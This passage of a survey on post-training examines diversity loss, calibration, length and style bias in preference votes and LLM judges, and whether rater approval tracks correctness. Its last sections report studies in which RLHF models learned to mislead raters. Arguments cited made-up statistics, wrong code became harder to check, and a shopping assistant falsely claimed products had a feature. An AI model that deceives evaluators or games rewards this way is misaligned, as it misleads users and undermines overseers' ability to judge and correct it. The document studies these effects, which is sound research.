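The base model is therefore the better choice for simulating a long negotiation, while the tuned model is probably better for one-off choices. However, base models need more careful prompting. The prompts ended in an unfinished piece of structured data for the model to complete, and when the researchers replaced it with plainer wording, the probability that base models assigned to valid decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%.

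### Which training stage reduces variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF reduces variety both among a model's answers to one prompt and across its answers to different prompts. Many people have since attributed this loss to RLHF in particular. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) checked this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* using 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released the model after every training stage.

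They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and averaged the distance between pairs of vectors. Over 15 tasks, the changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, were:

| Version | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
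| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of variety in both full recipes came from SFT, before any preference tuning. The Think model's SFT data consisted of reasoning traces from just two other models, which probably explains the size of its drop. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model, used data from more sources, and restored some of the variety. DPO, the only stage that learned from preference pairs, then removed 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think, which had little variety left. On this evidence, preference tuning does reduce variety, but it doesn't explain the whole difference between a base model and an assistant. The evidence covers one family of small models, and their reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards, so it doesn't show what a classic RLHF stage would have done.

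Different measures of variety can give opposite results. On story prompts, the distance in meaning between the Think model's stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20 after tuning, while a measure of variety in their wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A tester who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that tuning made the stories more varied.

Some of the lost variety was worthless because it came from the different ways a base model gets problems wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. Less than a tenth of the loss remained on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, but more than four fifths remained on IFEval, a set of checkable instructions.

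Varied answers are also useful when a tester samples many and takes the most common one. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, voting among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. A single answer from the Think model was still more accurate than the base model's vote, so trading variety for accuracy was worthwhile on these problems. The trade is harder to judge for stories. A language model judge preferred both tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but 16 stories from a tuned model were equivalent to only two or three different ones, compared with about seven from the base model.

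RL-Zero shows that a different training recipe can keep nearly all the variety, but it has drawbacks. Its versions scored only between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, and the judge liked their stories about as much as the base model's.

Attempts to restore variety after training have had mixed results. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without their usual reasoning, the final Think model's variety on summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. This doesn't support their conclusion that removing the reasoning never brings variety back. But the summaries also got much worse, with the win rate against reference summaries falling from 38% to 13%, so the extra variety may be mostly mistakes.

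Another approach is "verbalized sampling", a prompt that asks for several answers at once, along with their probabilities. As with asking for ten random numbers in one reply, the model can take into account what it has already written. The probabilities may not add much. In a test reported in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 87% of the possible answers to simple questions when asked for 100 answers this way, and 93% when simply asked to list them all. A small Llama model covered 94% with verbalized sampling and 92% with the plain request.

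People who have the weights can also put some of the base model's original layers back into the tuned model. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), this raised variety on open-ended questions in three model families while keeping most answers correct, and it helped even when combined with verbalized sampling. For someone who only wants a list of ideas, though, it is easier to ask for the whole list in one request.

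### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers to which it gives 70%, about 70% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Testers sort N answers into groups by confidence, compare accuracy with average confidence in each group, and weight the gaps by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

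Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence to 60 of its answers and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It gives 60% confidence to the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

In 2023 OpenAI published a comparison of the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers and how often those answers were correct, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The two matched closely for the base model. Post-training made the match much worse but barely changed GPT-4's average accuracy on exams.

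Newer open models show the same thing. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs on MMLU, with the tuned models in their normal chat format:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
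| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every tuned model was more accurate than its base model but worse calibrated. The average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22. Of that 0.16 increase, 0.13 appeared even when the tuned models got the base model's plain prompt, and the chat format added the other 0.03.

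A model can get a calibration error of zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, but that wouldn't help users decide which answers to check. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), doesn't have this flaw. It also got worse after tuning, rising from 0.15 to 0.23 on average.

RLHF is probably only one cause of the worse calibration. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that tuned models were also worse calibrated on trivia questions with free-form answers. In its tests, Olmo 2 was worse calibrated than its base model after every post-training stage. RLHF could still plausibly add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

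Calibration is easier to repair than variety, at least for people who can see the model's probabilities. The standard method, temperature scaling, uses questions with known answers to fit a single number that makes all the probabilities less extreme. On the trivia questions, it cut the calibration error of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B from 0.17 to 0.02. Tan and colleagues needed no known answers. They let the tuned model write the answer and used the base model's probabilities for that answer as the confidence, which cut the error to 0.03. Both methods left more error on SQuAD questions, where theirs reduced it from 0.53 to 0.30 and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.09. On MMLU, temperature scaling reduced the tuned Qwen2.5-7B's error only from 0.26 to 0.23, while using the base model's probabilities reduced it to 0.04.

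Most users see only text, so they would have to ask the model how sure it is. That works badly. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage, the average error was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for tuned ones. (They asked about all four options of each question, including the three wrong ones, so these errors aren't comparable with those in the table.)

The researchers did find that presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26. Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when it appeared to come from the user, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked. Part of the improvement in calibration may be an artefact, because three quarters of the answers in the test were wrong and anything that lowered confidence in every answer would have improved the score.

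Another option is to ask the question in several paraphrases and pool the answers, so that the measured uncertainty depends less on one phrasing. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Mapping from Meaning* and judge it by whether the uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. That separation helps in deciding which answers to check, but it doesn't require accurate percentages.

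Poor calibration does the most harm where nobody can check every answer. A clinic might send a model's least certain answers to a doctor, and an automated system might pause for human input when its confidence is low. Both arrangements fail if the model is as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers. A more accurate model can therefore be harder to use safely than a less accurate one whose confidence better indicates which answers are correct.

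Developers rarely publish the figures needed to tell how large the problem is in current assistants. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any. Developers could calculate calibration on most of the benchmarks in those reports, because each answer is either right or wrong and they can record the model's confidence in it.

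## Separating length and formatting from content in preference votes

Someone who compares two answers sees their length, layout and tone along with their content, and the vote doesn't record which of these decided it. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of these features by changing how they train models and by adjusting the votes statistically.

### Longer answers and higher rewards

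When OpenAI adjusted its 2020 summarization results for length, about a third of the feedback-tuned model's lead over the supervised one disappeared. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues examined how much of the reward gained in RLHF comes from length. They ran PPO on SFT versions of Llama-7B, using three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with the more upvoted answer counted as the preferred one. RLCD consists of synthetic conversations in which a model wrote the worse answers after being prompted, for example, to be unhelpful.

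The researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the rewards before and after PPO within each group, so a gain within a group can't come from longer answers. They also had language models compare the PPO model's outputs with the SFT model's on 500 prompts per dataset.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
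| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over SFT, longest of 8 SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers after PPO were as short as the SFT model's. A stronger KL penalty kept the average answer at 120 tokens, and the share was then 15%. Stack's SFT answers were already close to the length limit, so PPO had less room to raise the reward by lengthening them.

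The length-only runs replaced the reward model with a formula that scored an answer only by how close it came to a target length. Yet the resulting models won about as often as those trained with a reward model.

Length alone did not decide the judges' votes. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training made answers on WebGPT and RLCD even longer but less popular. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to write longer answers by being more descriptive. If that is right, training for length can improve the content a little. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the reward models added little beyond a crude length rule than that the whole gain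 came from presentation.

People mildly favoured longer answers, preferring them in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. But among several answers to the same WebGPT prompt, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. If scores and lengths are roughly normally distributed, the longer of two answers gets the higher score about 76% of the time. Singhal and colleagues traced this exaggeration to training. In most pairs, the reward models never gave either answer a clearly higher score. Where they did, the longer answer usually got it, whether or not people had preferred that answer.

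Attempts to remove the bias had mixed results. A length penalty on RLCD kept answers to 72 tokens, but they won only 44% of comparisons with those from standard PPO. On the other two datasets, the penalty stopped the reward from rising. Balancing the preference data, so that long and short answers won equally often, worked well on Stack, where answers fell to 148 tokens, shorter than before RLHF, and beat those from standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted people's choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. Preference training can evidently make answers both shorter and better, but only if the reward model can learn something besides length from the data.

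*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) summarizes later work that trains reward models to predict length and quality separately and extends the idea to DPO. The developers of Tülu 3 used a length-controlled form of DPO. Even so, *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to Lambert's textbook, gives an example in which the answer after DPO is about twice as long as the one after SFT.

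### AlpacaEval and its correction for length

Singhal and colleagues warned that the language models they used as judges might favour length too. Dubois and colleagues measured this bias in AlpacaEval, a popular automatic test. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer the same 805 instructions. Another copy of GPT-4 Turbo receives the two answers to each instruction in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate.

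The researchers asked several models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. This changed the win rates a great deal:

| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original score | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, original score | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

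The length-controlled score estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The θ terms are the general strengths of the two models. L is the length of an answer, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is the effect of length on the judge. The tanh levels off, so going from twice to three times the baseline's length matters less than the first doubling. The last term accounts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over the instructions.

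This changed the ranking of some preference-tuned models. Snorkel's DPO-tuned Mistral model, answering with the best of 16 samples, originally had a win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%, but its answers were almost twice as long. At equal length, the estimated win rates were 30.0% for the Mistral model and 40.4% for Claude. Dubois and colleagues found that the biggest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF, which fits the idea that their training had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

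Length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena's ranking did not correct for length at the time, so the closer match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's judge, favoured long answers more than human voters did. The closer match doesn't prove that the corrected score measures content alone.

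Developers can also exploit the correction. The researchers cut all of GPT-4's outputs to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate of the resulting set was 3.7%. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and estimated a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Penalizing large length effects in the fit reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure. Few developers would do this deliberately, but it shows that the estimate becomes unreliable when a model has written few answers about as long as the baseline's.

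### Style control on Arena

On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. In August 2024, the research group that then ran the site introduced a correction called style control in a post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*. It adds four differences between the answers to the regression: their length in tokens, and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages in markdown, the simple markup that chat sites turn into formatting. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

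$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{j=1}^{4}\gamma_j z_j\right)$$

where the β terms are the models' strengths, z₁ to z₄ are the style differences, and the γ terms show how strongly each difference sways voters. Before normalizing, the length feature is

$$z_{\text{length}} = \frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

Dividing by the sum makes the same length difference count for more when the answers are short. Twenty extra tokens give a value of 0.02 when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 when they have 20 and 40. The formatting features work the same way.

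The regression estimates strengths and style effects together. If long answers win more often than the models' strengths can explain, the length coefficient goes up, and models that habitually write long answers get less credit for their wins. The August 2024 rankings changed as follows:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
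| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Several models share sixth place because the ranking allows ties. On hard prompts, controlling for style moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to joint first and GPT-4o mini from fourth to eleventh. Small models with a polished style generally fell relative to larger ones that wrote more plainly. ChatGPT-4o stayed first in every version of the ranking, so style did not explain everything.

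In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and tone. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort each model's side of a conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. The coefficients from both analyses, all on normalized features, were:

| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
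| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | not included | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | not included | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | not included | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | not included | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | not included | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | not included | −0.003 |

Length had by far the largest effect. If the length feature was normalized to standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time when the two models were equally strong. An enthusiastic tone had about the same effect as headers. Without any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had customized that version of Maverick for human preference, according to an Arena statement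 quoted by Willison (2025).

Users in another arena also strongly preferred longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes comparisons inside a chat application, where users occasionally see a second answer next to the one from their current model. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for style moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

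Arena later made style control standard for its text ranking, in May 2025 according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses a similar method for its own votes. That July, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reported that the style coefficients had stayed fairly stable. Style affected votes differently for models that search the web, so in August 2025 Arena went back to plain Bradley–Terry scores as the default for search, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, and anyone can check the calculation with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the rankings.

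In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, and found two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if their developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression.

### A worked example

Suppose raters prefer a tuned model to a prompted base model 75% of the time. The tuned model's answers have 600 tokens and the base model's have 300. Suppose also that earlier votes gave a length coefficient of 1.5 on the feature before normalizing. (Arena's published 0.249 applies after normalizing, so it can't be used here.)

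The log-odds of a 75% win rate are ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. The length feature is (600 − 300)/(600 + 300) = 1/3, so length accounts for 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.50 of the log-odds. The remaining 0.60 corresponds to a win rate of about 65%. In Elo points, the lead shrinks from 191 to 104, so length explains a little under half of it.

The controlled win rate depends heavily on the coefficient. A value of 0.75 would give 70%, and a value of 3 would give 52%, which is almost no preference.

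If the tuned model's answers are always twice as long, these votes alone can't determine the length coefficient. The length feature would equal 1/3 in every comparison, so a regression couldn't separate a preference for length from a preference for the model. Arena avoids this by pooling votes on many models, which assumes that length sways voters equally whichever models they are comparing. AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model from prompts where the lengths differ, which fails if the lengths rarely differ. In the WebGPT experiment, the lengths before and after PPO barely overlapped. Length is therefore harder to separate from content when comparing a base model with its tuned version than when comparing two assistants with similar styles, which is the kind of comparison Arena's coefficients come from.

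### Problems with the correction

Longer answers often contain more content. A model that writes out its reasoning on a maths problem will produce a longer answer, and probably a better one. LMSYS gives this as an example of a factor that could raise both length and quality but isn't in the regression. The length coefficient would then include some of the voters' preference for good reasoning, and subtracting it would remove part of a real gain.

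Style control applies the same length coefficient to every answer, so it deducts as much for 300 tokens of useful worked steps as for 300 tokens of padding. The adjusted scores are probably too low for models whose extra length is informative and too high for models that ramble.

Loading time poses the same problem. Scale AI's users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users associate a wait with careful thought, but adds that the regression may be missing some other cause. Controlling for loading time alone dropped Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. But Scale AI also found that extended thinking helped on harder prompts, so the correction probably removed some credit for better content.

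None of the four features in Arena's original style correction measured tone, and its later ones still leave out most of what gives writing its voice. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted dashes in essays by 12 assistants and found that GPT-4.1 used more than 10 em dashes per 1,000 words, while Meta's Llama models used none. Nobody has shown that dashes win votes, but any uncorrected habit that did would raise the scores of the models that had it. Freeburg also found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used some markdown, so not all formatting comes from RLHF.

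It isn't always clear what should count as style. *MedArena* (2026), which collects votes from clinicians, controls for whether an answer has citations. A citation can make an answer look more reliable than it is, but it also gives a clinician something to check. Tone is similarly ambiguous. A refusal may well come across as dismissive, so the penalty for a negative tone could partly reflect voters' annoyance at not getting an answer.

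The coefficients also depend on what else the regression includes. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when LMSYS controlled for length as well as formatting, because answers with more lists tend to be longer. Smaller sets of votes give uncertain estimates. *RSI Arena* estimated a length coefficient of 0.169 (95% interval −0.036 to 0.370) in one stage of voting and 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) in the next.

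LMSYS calls its analysis observational and says it would like to run randomized trials, which could change an answer's length or layout while keeping the content the same. Until then, a style-controlled score is best read as the preference that remains after adjusting for a few measured features. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, warns that the remaining preference "should not be read as pure skill". The true effect of content need not lie between the corrected and uncorrected scores, because unmeasured style could put it below both.

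### Do LLM judges prefer style to correctness?

Developers now use LLM judges for many comparisons that people used to make, and judges differ widely in how much style affects their verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested them on 375 controlled pairs and found style bias scores between 0.10 and 0.76 before correction. The bias towards long answers varied by model family, so a correction designed for one company's judge may not work for another's.

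Judges can also favour their own developer's models. Dubois and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large to judge five models. The win rates varied considerably between judges, but all three ranked the models in the same order, and both Claude and Mistral rated GPT-4 Turbo above themselves. This agreement is only limited reassurance, because the judges could all share a bias towards the same style.

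A judge's agreement with human or other reference labels can also mislead. *JudgeProfile* (2026) examined 17 datasets that supply a preferred answer for each pair. Correctness predicted the preferred answer better than chance in all 17. Always choosing the more verbose answer matched the labels 79% of the time in a dataset called Nectar, but only 27% of the time, well below chance, in one called PPE Best-of-K. A high score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a judge bases its choices on correctness.

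*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tests content against presentation more directly. It uses pairs of one right and one wrong answer, in which one of the two includes features that resemble evidence, such as source titles, citation markers or statements that look like verification. The judge should choose the right answer whether or not it has these features. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the paper counts ties separately from right and wrong choices. This matters because a judge told to ignore presentation could avoid the bias by declaring more ties, which would make it fairer but less able to tell good answers from bad ones.

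These biases matter most to estimates of how much RLHF helps when the same kind of preference shapes both the training and the test. If a reward model favors long answers, RLHF will train the language model to write them, and a judge with the same bias will rate the result as an improvement. Lambert writes that RLHF brought large gains on AlpacaEval and similar tests without proportional gains on Arena, where real users vote.

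### Whether style counts as usefulness

Lambert nevertheless objects to treating style as something to subtract, because he thinks it is tied to the information itself. He argues that retelling a familiar story well can produce a new bestseller. If RLHF only made models more fun to use, he says, "that is delivered value." He points to Llama 3's Instruct models, which did very well on Arena. People credited their personality, which was wittier and more succinct than that of other models of the time, so good style doesn't have to mean long answers.

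The Tülu 3 example supports part of this view. Lambert compares the model's explanations of RLHF from before and after DPO and judges the information similar. The later answer is longer and has headings and numbered points, so a reader can quickly find the section on applications or challenges. It also explains that a system can work out a reward function from pairwise comparisons, a central idea the earlier answer leaves out. A voter who preferred the later answer would have had a reason beyond its appearance, although it would be worse for someone who wanted a two-sentence definition.

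The argument against counting style is that it can make an answer seem better than it is. Lambert himself notes that long answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly. A voter on a website may only skim both answers, while someone who relies on an answer has to read all of it and deal with any mistakes. Clear steps help a person reset a router, but the same layout is harmful around a wrong drug dose if it makes the reader less likely to check the dose.

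Training for style can also reduce ability. Lambert quotes Alibaba's Qwen developers, who found that DPO improved their early models' human preference results but lowered their benchmark scores. He also describes many models from 2023 and 2024 whose developers claimed they rivaled GPT-4 on chat tests. Few people used these models because they did not perform as well in general use.

He offers Starling Beta, released in March 2024, as an example of getting the balance right. Its developers took an existing chat model, OpenChat, and added only a reward model and PPO. Starling Beta rose 10 places on Arena, and its answers became longer. This is unusually direct evidence that RLHF can please real users, since the starting model was already an assistant. But Arena had no style control at the time, so the 10-place rise includes any votes the answers won by being longer.

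Developers can decide how much weight to give style when they choose which version of a model to release. The Olmo 3 team chose a checkpoint with higher scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning instead of the ones that LLM judges rated highest in chat.

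## Whether rater approval tracks correctness

Researchers can test whether rater approval tracks correctness by using tasks with known answers. Raters judge outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which is which, and the researchers compare the change in approval with the change in correctness. This is more direct than adjusting votes for length and formatting, which doesn't show whether the answers people liked were right.

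Both measures matter because approval can rise for two reasons. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct, T the share of correct outputs that raters approve, and F the share of wrong outputs that they approve (the false positive rate). Then

$$\text{approval} = cT + (1-c)F$$

Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is then 60%. If it rises to 66% after training, the share of correct outputs may have risen to 65%. But approval would also reach 66% if only half the outputs were still correct and raters now approved 52% of the wrong ones.

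Raters who make mistakes at a constant rate are less of a problem, since they only make a real gain look smaller (here, 6 points instead of 15). Approval becomes misleading when training changes how often raters are wrong.

### Approval rose and correctness did not

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this test on two tasks. In the first, QuALITY, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. In the second, APPS, the model wrote programs to solve problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

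Both starting models had 7 billion parameters and had already been through SFT, so the comparison covers only what reinforcement learning added. The team then trained them with PPO, using three rewards. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments (the task-specific reward) and another on Chatbot Arena votes (the general reward). There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the team rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. They based this rule on a pilot study in which raters wrote only two or three simple tests per program. Its results correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation between two raters' verdicts (0.63).

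For each task, the team sampled 250 questions and had people judge both models' outputs. The 35 readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The 10 programmers, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts, and nobody judged the same question twice.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
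|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Approval of wrong outputs | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last row covers only questions that both models got wrong.

If correctness stayed constant, the first two rows also show how the change in approvals was split between wrong and correct answers. Approving a wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving a correct one raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate. Approvals of wrong answers therefore rose by half the sum of the changes in the two rates, and approvals of correct answers by half the difference. With the general reward, 8.4 of the 9.4 extra points were approvals of wrong answers. In programming, practically all the extra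 approvals were of wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approvals of correct ones fell by 4.8.

The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result. The readers used their full three minutes for both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs, so lower effort doesn't explain it either.

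Raters may have done worse after RLHF because wrong answers became harder to spot. Arguments for wrong answers had sometimes contradicted themselves, but after RLHF they were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. One argument about open-access journals included made-up economic statistics, and a reader cited them as a reason for agreeing. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so raters had to rely on a handful of tests. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The SFT model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

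As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less than in the main experiment. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the larger increase, rather than reinforcement learning itself. Overall approval rose only slightly or fell, so raters can also miss a real improvement. In the reading task, training had rewarded only the choice of answer, and the accompanying explanations were generally unconvincing.

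### Problems with the experiment

The readers would have had to read well over 1,000 words a minute to finish a typical passage in the time allowed. Even before RLHF, their error rate was above 40% on a choice between two answers, where guessing gives 50%. With the task-specific reward, it rose above 50%. The reading results therefore describe people who could check only part of the source, which is true of many users but not necessarily of a careful evaluator.

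Wen and colleagues also used small models and trained each one only on the task they tested it on. Developers train assistants on far more varied prompts, and a reward model trained on many kinds of answers may be harder to exploit. The researchers acknowledge that they covered only two tasks and did not compare raters of different skill.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a more serious problem in the experiment's code. During training, the reading model received only about the first 482 tokens of each story. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check these shortened stories, it judged that about 86% to 88% did not contain enough to settle the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could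 not check it against the story.

The critics first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose but accuracy did not. They then gave both the model and the general reward model the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

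This reverses the finding about correctness, at least for one reward on one task. But the improved model started at 49% even with the full story, which Chandna and colleagues attribute mainly to limited work on SFT. Some of the 23-point rise is therefore probably an access gain that better SFT would also have produced.

They also did not repeat the human study. A model can become more accurate overall and still be more persuasive when it is wrong, so nobody knows whether approval of wrong answers would have risen after the fixes. They did not rerun the programming experiment either, though its flaws were milder. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

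Wen and colleagues told the critics that they limited the reward models' information deliberately, because real raters can't check long texts either. This limit is reasonable to study, but their paper presents the set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline and doesn't mention the missing stories. The reading experiment is best taken as evidence of what happens when the reward can't depend on the facts. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The programming result has held up better, though its reward came from two simple tests rather than human preferences.

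### When the model has the facts and the rater doesn't

A later paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), trained shopping assistants that could always see a full table of three products' features and prices, so missing information can't explain its result. The customer could not see the table and had to ask. Llama 3.1 70B played the customers and also rated the assistants.

The researchers scored each customer's outcome. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable option scored 1.

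When raters gave their ratings right after the conversation, training raised satisfaction but pushed the purchase score below zero, meaning that, on average, customers would have done better to buy nothing. One assistant trained this way told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when neither did. When raters saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving their ratings, both satisfaction and the purchase score rose during training.

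The assistants had the information they needed to be honest, so their dishonesty came from what the raters could see when they gave their ratings. The evidence is limited because the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and the training feedback was simulated. However, in a separate study by Liang and colleagues, real people also got better results from the assistant trained on outcomes.

### Confident wording hides errors

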